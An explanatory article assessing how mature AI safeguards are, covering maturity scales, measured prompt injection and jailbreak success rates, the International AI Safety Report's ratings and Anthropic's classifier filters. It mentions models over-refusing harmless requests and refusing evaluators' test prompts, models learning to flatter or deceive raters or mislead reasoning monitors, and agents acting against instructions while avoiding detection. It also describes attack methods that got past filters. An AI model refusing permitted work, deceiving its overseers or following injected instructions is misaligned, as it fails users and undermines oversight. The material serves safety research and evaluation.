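# How mature are AI safety methods? Judging the evidence for claimed progress

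## What makes a safety method established, partial or unsolved

An AI safety method, or safeguard, is a technique meant to stop an AI system from causing a specified kind of harm. Most methods in use today protect large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write text and code, and increasingly carry out tasks for users. Developers regularly announce that a new safeguard works or that an old one has become much better. How much confidence such a claim deserves depends on which attacks the safeguard faced, who ran them, and whether the result held up afterwards. The grades "established", "partial" and "unsolved" summarise that judgement.

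### Safeguards, attacks and scores

A developer can place safeguards at several points. It can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, lists this under capability limitation. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and trains the model to decline harmful requests. A content filter, or classifier, is a separate model or program that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. Filters help only while the developer controls the machines that run the model. Anyone can download and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so a user can leave out the filter and can often train away the refusals too.

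In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gives the model an input that makes it provide help its developer trained it, or set it up, to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email, a file or a web page that the model reads while working, and the model follows them against the wishes of the user, who is usually the victim. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces this weakness to the design of current AI agents, meaning models that use tools and take actions. An agent generally gets the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted outside data in one combined input, with no clear separation between them.

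A red team is a group of people, or a program, that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Its attacks may be static (fixed in advance, without regard to the defence) or adaptive (designed or adjusted to beat that particular defence). Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often. CAISI tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024, and found that the strongest existing hijacking attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on one set of tasks and measuring them on another. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks, developed in a simulated office workspace, also worked in simulated travel, banking and Slack settings.

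Those percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of attacks, or of harmful requests under attack, that get the harmful result. Which of the two a study counts matters a good deal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a published comparison in which a new jailbreak scored 89% and an older one 31% against the same Llama 2 model. For the 89%, the experimenters generated 392 responses to each harmful request and passed the most promising one to the judge, the program that decides whether an attack has worked. For the 31%, they generated one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests from another study, with no jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model. They sent each request 50 times, with the randomness of the model's output turned up, and for 83% of the requests at least one response counted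 as a success.

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless. Evaluations therefore also measure over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking harmless requests. Developers usually publish both rates in a system card, their report on a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model refuses malicious requests in coding work much more reliably than its predecessor, but also over-refuses more.

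### What exactly gets the grade

A grade applies to a method's use against a specific threat, because the same method can be mature for one use and not for another. In an example from outside AI, the US agency NOAA Fisheries' *Assessing Technology Readiness* describes radar as fully mature for avoiding collisions with ships. For avoiding collisions with whales, radar is still at the stage of feasibility studies, with mixed results so far, even though the equipment is much the same.

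A safeguard's grade also depends on the attacker and the setting. A content filter may be established against casual misuse by people who ask once and give up, but only partial against a skilled attacker with a week to work on it. VentureBeat reported results for two settings from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model used a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the breach rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Opus 4.6 therefore needs a separate grade for prompt injection resistance in each setting.

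The description of the threat should also include the kind of harm. CAISI found an average success rate of 57% across five malicious tasks, but the tasks ranged from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to downloading and running a malicious script. The script task had a high success rate, and it makes further attacks possible. A low rate on a task such as copying and deleting a user's files would still deserve attention, because one success does so much damage.

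### Existing scales of maturity

Engineers have graded the maturity of technologies for half a century. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* dates the first scale to 1974, when the researcher Stan Sadin devised seven levels. NASA formally defined the levels in 1989 and expanded the scale to nine in the 1990s. Industry and other agencies adopted the nine-level version.

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, adapted the idea to AI measurement in *Benchmark Readiness Level* (a benchmark is a standard set of test tasks). Kwa proposed ranking safety-relevant properties of models, such as cyberattack skill or misaligned goals, by how well anyone can measure them. The table shows the proposal beside NOAA Fisheries' wording of the original scale.

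| Level | Technology Readiness Levels | Benchmark Readiness Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic research with no application in view | The property has a theoretical link to existential risk |
| 2 | Applied research towards a practical aim | A working definition exists for today's leading models and for superintelligent ones |
| 3 | Proof of concept | The behaviour appears in artificial settings; first measurements may have large flaws |
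| 4 | Successful evaluation in a laboratory | A benchmark exists but may measure the wrong core skills |
| 5 | Successful evaluation in a relevant environment | The benchmark measures roughly the right thing, by a reproducible method |
| 6 | Demonstration of a prototype in a relevant or test environment | A high-validity benchmark, with results for many leading models and red-teaming of its validity |
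| 7 | Prototype works in an operational or near-real environment | Extensive validity checks, and reasonable attempts to catch models manipulating their scores |
| 8 | Finished system works for its users, who have approved it | Left blank |
| 9 | Routine use | Valid outside the laboratory, and accurate even for a deceptive superintelligence |

Kwa placed cyberattack skill at level 4, factual knowledge at 7 and misaligned goals at 2. Kwa ends the draft proposal by asking readers whether the idea is doomed. The proposal matters for safeguards because nobody can show that a method reduces deception without a decent measure of deception. But a benchmark at level 7 could also show that every known safeguard fails.

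The older scale has a different gap because it doesn't account for people who study a technology in order to defeat it, as jailbreakers study content filters. A technology moves up the scale by working in more realistic settings, so a filter that millions of people use every day is at level 9, and it would stay there even after someone found a reliable way around it.

Several groups have adapted the readiness levels to AI, mostly to address another worry, that learned systems can fail unpredictably when conditions change. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that a military AI system could reach level 7, a prototype in its operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They add five gates: alignment with commanders' intent, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness.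 Their framework calls for red-teaming under as many adversarial conditions "as feasible", but it doesn't specify how strong an attack must be for surviving it to count.

Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, review this family of scales. A version for the European Commission plots readiness against generality, and only narrow applications reach the top. Another, for machine learning projects, lets a technology drop back to an earlier level when problems appear. Case studies with a defence version found that commercially mature systems, at level 9 on the old scale, could score as low as 1 once assessors considered risks specific to AI. Vasquez and colleagues' own scale scores a project by its lowest-scoring dimension, so a serious legal doubt about the training data limits the overall score however good the experiments are. All of these scales grade an application or a project,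 and an attack on a safeguard is at most one consideration among many.

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) treats evidence more usefully than the other schemes. It rates 40 capabilities of an AI agent, such as controlling consequential actions and protecting secrets, and separately records how strong the evidence for each one is, from documentation alone to independent testing. (The assurance levels in the Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating security products, work on a similar principle.) Naik and colleagues applied the model to 30 public agent projects using only code and documentation. No release could earn more than two of the seven stripes, because higher levels require evidence from actual runs. They have not yet validated the levels. The model grades whether an agent has the right controls, which they deliberately keep separate from the outcome of an attack.

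Other grading schemes assess things less closely related to safety methods. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (2026) grades prompts, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) grades companies' written safety policies from A to F, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the companies themselves. *AGI Safety*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, says that most proposed solutions to the alignment problem have very low readiness levels, but it assigns no numbers.

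No standards body, regulator or AI developer appears to have adopted a maturity scale for safety methods themselves, though the International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by many governments, comes close by rating safeguards. Naik and colleagues ran 600 literature queries in October 2026, and the maturity and readiness schemes they describe cover agents, codebases and organisations. The three grades below are therefore working definitions with no official standing.

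### Three grades and five tests

A method is established if it works against a stated threat under the strongest available tests, outsiders have confirmed this, and it is in routine use with known error rates. It is partial if it measurably reduces a harm but fails under known conditions, or if most of the evidence for it comes from its developer. A problem is unsolved if no method has withstood strong tests, or if there is no agreed way to test one. Grouping these two situations is a little crude, but in both a user has no method to rely on.

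Five tests decide between the grades.

1. *The claim names a threat and an attacker.* Chouldechova and colleagues would have testers specify what counts as a successful attack, which harmful requests the test represents, and what resources and information the attacker has. Studies often skip this. The 160 plain requests mentioned above came from a study that presented them as violations of AI companies' usage policies, and they include a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A high success rate on such a list reveals very little about safety.

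2. *The method survives the strongest attack available.* After some 6,000 attempts at prompt injection had failed against one system, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about such attacks, warned that this guarantees nothing against someone with a more sophisticated approach. If the attempts were independent, they would put the success rate of attacks of that kind below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. They put no limit at all on attacks of another kind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to compare the two sorts of evidence. Imagine an attack campaign that breaks unsafe models nine times in ten and safe ones once in ten. If it fails once, that failure is worth as much as roughly 4,400 harmless answers on a fixed benchmark where the unsafe model errs once in 1,000 prompts and the safe one once in 2,000. An attack that breaks safe and unsafe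 models equally often is worth nothing as a test, however impressive its success rate. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, but the point holds for any test: a failed attack is good news only if the attack would probably have beaten a weaker defence.

3. *Someone other than the developer confirms it.* Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house, with outside testers contributing some. This is normal for the industry. Public contests offer a wider check, and CAISI helped to analyse one in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Confirmation can also be awkward for a practical reason. Several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the earlier Claude Fable 5, as DeepLearning.AI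 reported in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, because the model refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a less capable model.

4. *Its error rates and costs in real use are on record.* Rare harms are the hard part here. A model that errs on 1% of prompts will get through 299 independent prompts without a slip less than 5% of the time, so a modest benchmark can catch it. Now suppose the question is whether the harm rate is one in 1,000 or half that. By Kaur's calculation, a clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the worse answer by 0.77, which hardly settles anything. For harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not cut those odds by half. The judge makes mistakes as well. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks truly succeed half the time against two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates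 come out at 46% and 60%, because the judge's mistakes run in different directions. On the side of costs, Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers will go on blocking some benign or borderline uses, as the price of a wider safety margin.

5. *There is evidence that it holds for newer and more capable models.* CeSIA lists scalability among the more widely accepted requirements for a solution to alignment: the method must keep working as the system's abilities grow. NASA's scale has a strict rule for a comparable case. If an engineer proposes a major improvement to a fuel cell at level 9, the new idea starts again at level 1 and the old design keeps its 9, according to NASA. A new model probably deserves something milder than a full reset, but it does reopen the question. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than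 other recent Claude models, although it was more capable than its predecessor on most tasks. It was also the company's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. Progress on one threat can go with a step back on another.

A method that passes all five tests is established for the threat in question. One that lowers a harm but fails any of the tests is partial, and it is useful to report which ones it failed. Every grade needs a date, because the "strongest available attack" changes and a method can lose its grade as soon as a stronger attack appears. Naming the attacker mostly answers the objection that no safeguard could ever pass because a determined enough attacker can beat anything. A filter that reliably stops casual misuse can be graded established for casual misuse, even if a determined attacker could get past it.

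### Repeated attempts

Attackers can usually try again, and a rate for single attempts then gives a misleading picture. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time. Each try fails with probability 0.99. If the tries are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, all of 100 tries fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63,

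or about 63%. The general formula is 1 − (1 − p)^n for n tries with success probability p. At 1% per try, 69 tries give even odds and 300 give about 95%. To hold the risk over 100 tries down to 1%, a developer would need a single-try rate of about 0.01%, a hundred times lower.

The independence assumption often fails, though, because some requests are much easier to get through than others. Suppose an attacker tries each of 100 harmful requests once. The reported attack success rate averages 1% whether every request succeeds on 1% of tries or one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do. After 100 tries at each request, the attacker can expect about 63 requests to have succeeded at least once in the first case, but only one in the second. If half the requests succeed on 2% of tries and the other half never succeed, the average rate is still 1%, but the expected number is about 43.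 Whenever requests differ like this, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the danger from repetition.

In real measurements, repeated attacks succeed less often than they would if every try were independent and equally likely to work. When CAISI repeated its five hijacking tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Independent tries at a uniform 57% would have raised it to practically 100%. Likewise, the single-try rate of 17.8% against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface would have passed 99% within 25 tries, but VentureBeat reported 78.6% after 200. The remaining cases are presumably mostly ones where the attack fails nearly every time.

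In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate how attack success rates vary across requests instead of using only the average. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single try but overtook it by the fifteenth.

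Tries can also depend on each other because people learn. An attacker who studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt becomes more likely to succeed, so 63% is too low. Once somebody posts a working jailbreak, the next person's chance rises above 1%. A developer can lower the overall chance of success by suspending accounts after a few suspicious requests, since most attackers will then never reach their hundredth try.

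## The International AI Safety Report's ratings of safeguards

The closest thing to an official grading of safeguards is a table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The series originated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments asked for a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. According to the official press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire), the UK government commissioned the February 2026 edition and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers in a team of more than 30.

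Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, to senior advisers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied reviewers, so the companies whose safeguards are rated in the table could comment. The writers decided which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility for the text.

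### The verdicts

The table lists 17 safeguards. Each entry has an explanation of the technique, a sentence in its favor and then a reservation. This section shortens eight of the entries and translates them into the grades "established", "partial" and "unsolved".

| Safeguard | Approval | Reservation | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filters | "Very effective" at reducing accidental harms and misuse | Cost extra computing power; some attacks get through | Partial against skilled attackers; possibly established against casual misuse |
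| Adversarial training (training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them) | "Effective" at making models resist misuse | Robustness problems persist | Partial |
| Learning from human feedback (rewarding answers that people rate highly) | "Effective" at teaching beneficial behaviour | Too much weight on approval can make models deceptive or flattering | Partial |
| Chain-of-thought monitors (checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) | "Effective" for spotting flaws in reasoning | Can be unreliable; models trained to show harmless reasoning can learn to mislead | Partial |
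| Data curation (removing harmful material from training data) | "Can be useful" | Errors, and difficulty at large scale | Partial |
| Unlearning (training a finished model to lose a harmful capability) | A targeted way to remove capabilities | Can lack robustness and damage other abilities | Partial in hosted models; unsolved in open-weight ones |
| Interpretability and verification tools (reading a model's internal workings, or proving facts about it) | Allow more confident assurances of safety | Rely on assumptions; rarely competitive in practice | Unsolved |
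| Watermarks and metadata (marks of origin in AI-generated content) | Make AI-generated content easier to detect | People can forge or remove them | Partial against careless users; unsolved against anyone hiding the origin |

Bengio and colleagues rate only one of the 17 safeguards, content filters, "very effective". They rate adversarial training, human feedback, chain-of-thought monitors and sandboxing (keeping an AI agent from acting directly on the outside world) "effective". They don't define these terms in the table or the surrounding discussion, and they use them loosely. In the table, they say data curation "can be useful", but in the text that follows, they call filtering training data "an effective mitigation against some undesired capabilities". Later they report that removing harmful examples from the training data can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than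 defences added afterwards.

So the difference between "can be useful" and "effective" carries very little information. "Very effective" may carry a bit more, since the report uses it only once. But the text accompanying that rating calls monitoring and filtering tools only "often effective" and warns that they are imperfect, especially against attacks designed to defeat them.

The favorable ratings are also for different jobs. Filters are rated for reducing accidents and misuse, and chain-of-thought monitors for finding flaws in a model's reasoning. Even if the adjectives were precisely defined, no one could use the ratings to rank one safeguard above the other.

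The ratings also differ in how closely their evidence is tied to AI companies. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a shorter report between the annual editions, puts an asterisk beside a reference if an AI company published it, or if it is a preprint with at least half its authors at such companies. The table's favourable ratings of human feedback and chain-of-thought monitors each rest on one reference with an asterisk, while those of content filters and adversarial training each rest on one reference without.

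### Where the translation is uncertain

The filters row is the hardest to convert because it lists misuse as the threat without giving the attacker's skill or the filters' error rates. Only tests of particular filters can show how skilled an attacker they stop.

The grade for unlearning depends on whether users can retrain the model. According to the November 2025 update, researchers have reversed unlearning by retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples. Anyone can do this to an open-weight model, so unlearning is graded as unsolved for those models. If a developer hosts its own model and doesn't let customers retrain it, suppressing a capability may still reduce harm.

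The grade for interpretability and verification is perhaps unfair, because the row combines two lines of research whose main purpose is checking a model. In one proof of concept, tools for analysing a model's internal computation helped evaluators identify harmful behaviour. Mathematical proofs of safety are further from use. They assume that test conditions match deployment conditions, nobody has tried them against many types of adversary, and they don't yet scale to large models.

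Another reason human feedback fits the grades badly is that there is often no attacker. The usual failure is that people reward an answer they like over a correct one, and the model learns to please them. The method is partial because this failure condition is known, but an attack success rate would not measure it.

Bengio and colleagues write that safeguards differ in how common they are, how effective they are and how well they are proven in the real world. Their examples illustrate only the first difference: developers use adversarial training on almost all leading models, while interpretability and formal verification have seen little use in products. The report's table rates adversarial training favorably for effectiveness, but the text adds that attackers consistently find new ways past it and that modern systems "remain persistently vulnerable". The report describes the evidence from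 real-world use as limited for safeguards in general.

An established method needs all three properties. Wide adoption is the easiest to observe but the weakest evidence, since a developer may reasonably adopt a cheap safeguard that stops only some attacks.

### Have prompt injection attacks become less successful?

The 2026 edition uses a chart to support its statement that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than before. Each point is a major model released between May 2024 and August 2025, and its height shows how often prompt injection attacks succeeded within ten attempts shortly after release. The caption describes the rates as reported by AI developers. They come from a study by Zou and colleagues, as cited by Anthropic, whose models are among those compared.

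The November update has an earlier version of the chart, covering April 2024 to July 2025, in which Bengio and colleagues put the success rate at about half within ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, that would be about 6.7% per attempt, which sounds much safer.

The claim lost some of its qualifications as it was repeated. The body of the November update describes the rate as "falling slightly over time". In February the description was just "falling", and the section's summary applied it to attacks designed to bypass safeguards in general, although the chart covers only prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* gave the figure of about 50% in ten attempts in a sentence that didn't specify the model, date or setting.

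Later figures for the best-defended models are better. A benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan most closely matches the chart's measure. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single very strong attack broke through that model's safeguards 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two rates would have been 38% and 99%. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%.

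In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, and its September successor was the company's most robust model so far on a similar outside test. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol as 97.13% robustness when the malicious instructions arrive in outside material and 99.99% for direct injection. The first figure implies a failure rate of 2.87%, but on a different scale from Gray Swan's.

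The choice of test can affect the measured attack success rate more than a year of progress does. In the public contest that CAISI helped to analyse, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time, about a ninth of the model's single-attempt rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in 272,000 attempts overall, or about 3%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the most vulnerable at 8.5%. This rate counts all the contestants' attempts, including first tries and failed experiments, so it can't go on a chart of success within ten attempts.

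Even one company's figures can't always be compared across models. When Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, it relied partly on a new benchmark. The 17.8% single-try rate for Opus 4.6 is much higher than the rate for the earlier Opus 4.5, but it was measured in a different setting, a graphical interface, so the difference doesn't show that the newer model is less resistant.

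The downward trend has probably held for the leading models, but the published numbers aren't enough to measure its size. A recurring contest might help. Gray Swan held its prompt injection arena six times between late 2025 and August 2026, in partnership with the British and American government institutes and major developers, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection. If the organisers also tested a few old models against each round's new attacks, they could distinguish changes in the models from changes in the attackers. Reusing old attacks would be less informative because developers can train on them. He and Zharmagambetov shared their attack data with the developers, who can use it to train their next models. That is good for users, but a low score on familiar attacks is weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones, and retests by stronger attackers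 are much harder tests.

### How the wording has changed

The earliest edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), stated that no known method provides strong assurances against harm from general-purpose AI. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published that January, said that training had made models safer, but that no current method could reliably prevent "even overtly unsafe actions". It added that attackers could get around adversarial training with low to moderate effort and still had the advantage overall.

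By November 2025, the report's summary was describing attackers as "sophisticated". That update described methods for resisting them as improving, and human feedback as well established. By February 2026, the report was calling adversarial training "an effective method", and it warned more generally that safeguards "do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts". The words "in all contexts" weaken the warning considerably, because it is true of a safeguard that fails in only one context as well as one that fails in most.

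Some of this change reflects real improvement, such as the lower prompt injection rates, but some probably comes from the format. The table's format calls for a favourable sentence about every safeguard, and the January 2025 discussion had no such table. The running text changed less. The 2026 report still states that developers can't fully prevent models from giving instructions for crimes, and that users sometimes get harmful answers just by rephrasing a request or breaking it into steps.

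The report's wording on unlearning seems to have softened while the evidence for the technique weakened, so a reader who compared only the wording would conclude that the technique had improved. The January 2025 text warned that current techniques often suppress harmful information without removing it robustly. The November update added the finding about fewer than 100 examples. Three months later, the table's reservation was that unlearning algorithms "can be non-robust", which is milder than either.

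### What an expert synthesis can and can't settle

There are good reasons to rely on a report like this. Few readers could find and weigh the research on 17 safeguards themselves, and a claim that remains after review by rival companies, academics and government nominees is less likely to be one company's marketing. Readers can trace each rating to its sources through the references, and each favourable rating comes with a reservation. The table is a better starting point than any single system card for finding out whether a safeguard has any serious evidence behind it.

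The report ages quickly, though. The newest model on the prompt injection chart was six months old at publication and about 16 months old by December 2026. The organisers introduced the Key Updates because the field was "evolving too quickly for a single annual report", according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

More frequent updates don't reveal information that companies keep to themselves. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards, and that the public doesn't know how much the training of the most advanced models uses AI to help people judge difficult answers. VentureBeat reports that the testing firm Promptfoo found jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% over several turns of conversation. OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figures,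 so a review that drew only on system cards would have missed the higher rate.

The November update reported that few shared metrics are available for the maturity and real-world performance of safeguards. Careful wording can't make up for this, because without such metrics panel members can agree to call a safeguard "effective" while having different failure rates in mind, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

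Bengio's public statements are harsher than the table. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he said that the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but "offer no convincing technical solutions". Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported that two months earlier, as co-chair of a separate UN scientific panel, he had said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That statement is close to the wording of the 2024 interim report and doesn't contradict the 2026 table, which offers no guarantees and doesn't necessarily represent the chair's views. The Security Council speech was mainly about AI agents that act against their instructions and try to avoid detection, whereas the table's one "very effective" rating is for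 filters that reduce accidents and misuse.

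## Filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs

Content filters are the one safeguard that Bengio and colleagues rate "very effective", but how well they work depends heavily on who is trying to get past them. Anthropic has published two long papers that describe its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, in detail, from their training data to the attacks that beat them.

### How a filter works

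When a user sends a request, the input filter scores it by estimating the probability that it is harmful. If the score is above a threshold the developer has set, the service refuses. Otherwise the main model starts to answer, and an output filter scores the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output filter that estimates, after every token (a word or part of a word), the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, including the part not yet written. Once the estimate crosses the threshold, the service cuts the answer off.

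Each filter makes up for a weakness in the other. An attacker may disguise a request well enough to pass the input filter, but the answer can still be recognisably about chemical weapons. If the attacker instead gets the model to answer in code, the output filter may not detect the harmful content, so Sharma and colleagues trained the input filter to block attempts to set up such codes. Errors in the software around the filters can also weaken the protection. One report in Anthropic's bug bounty seemed to show that an attacker had completely defeated the filters, but the company then found a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged the answer.

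The "constitution" is a list of written rules that names permitted subjects, such as common medications and high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues had a language model without safety training write requests on all these subjects, with both harmful and harmless answers. They made more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and they prompted a model to invent new attacks. Then they added ordinary harmless requests and trained language models to tell harmful examples from harmless ones. To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the rules and generate new data.

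Training the output filter is harder, because each example has a single label for the whole text and the filter has to judge it from the first few words. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises

λ · L + Σ BCE(y, pₜ), summed over t = 1 to T.

Here y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and pₜ is the filter's estimate after t tokens. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows steeply when the filter is confident and wrong. L is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, which the developers add with weight λ to stabilise training.

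Lowering a filter's threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two filters and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. For instance, the filters could raise the rate of wrong refusals by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

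### Three systems in one paper

The abstract of the January 2025 paper reports over 3,000 hours of red teaming, a small rise in refusals and a moderate amount of extra computation. Sharma and colleagues tested three systems, and these results do not all come from the same one. Two of the systems covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the third covered only chemical weapons.

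| System | Test | Result | Effect on Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN prototype | Human red team, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | About 44% refused |
| Improved CBRN filters | Replay of a sample of the red team's prompts | Fewer successes than against the prototype | About 1.74% wrongly refused |
| Improved filters for chemical weapons | Automated set of jailbreaks | Success fell from 86% to under 5% | Refusals up 0.38 percentage points |

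Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They had to get answers to ten questions, for a bounty of up to $15,000 per report. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. But the prototype refused 44% of traffic, so it would hardly have been usable as a service.

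The result also depends on the definition of a universal jailbreak. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at half detail, so the red team would have found nine universal jailbreaks if the definition had required only most questions at half detail. Sharma and colleagues think many of those answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had learned to get high scores from the automatic grader with very long answers or harmless-sounding versions of the questions. No report answered more than five questions at full detail.

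A universal jailbreak is more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. The most successful red teamer got fully detailed answers to six out of ten questions. If a project had ten steps, each with an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer, an attacker would have about a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of getting all ten. Real steps aren't independent, and an attacker can retry the ones that fail, so this calculation only roughly shows why partial protection may still help.

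The fall from 86% to under 5% (4.4% in Anthropic's announcement) was measured on the filters for chemical weapons, using a prepared set of attacks. Some attacks were of new kinds and some specifically targeted filters, but no attacker adjusted them after seeing this system's refusals. The filters added roughly 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. They also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

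Even the 86% depends on how Sharma and colleagues chose the attacks, because they had removed every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model with no safety training. On a random sample of the human red team's prompts, such a model gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time, probably because people had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters. Ordinary safety training reduced the rate to 14%, an input filter to 2%, and both filters together to 0.5%.

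In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration version with eight levels. The company reported more than 300,000 messages and an estimated 3,700 hours of effort. Four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants in the earlier bug bounty had spent a similar amount of effort without finding a universal jailbreak.

### A cheaper successor

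Anthropic's further testing found two kinds of attack that beat the older filters. One scatters a harmful request through harmless material, and the other disguises the answer so that nobody can interpret it without seeing the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, note that these attacks also make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers, since a better attack might weaken the model even less.

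The first remedy was an exchange filter, which judges the answer together with the request. This made attacks harder but used 50% more compute than the old pair of filters. The next version put a small filter that needs little compute in front, so that the larger one examines only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, a linear probe does the first screening. The probe applies a simple formula to the main model's internal activity, which the model produces anyway, so it needs almost no extra compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate filter, and the system then combines both scores.

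The probe needed a change in training. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening and only one later turns dangerous. With the usual penalty at every token, the probe learns to score the opening at about 0.5, because half the examples that start this way are labeled "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each token's penalty by the probe's harm score for that token. Scores on a harmless opening then add little to the total penalty, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer adds a lot. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger a refusal.

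| System | Computing cost (old filters = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

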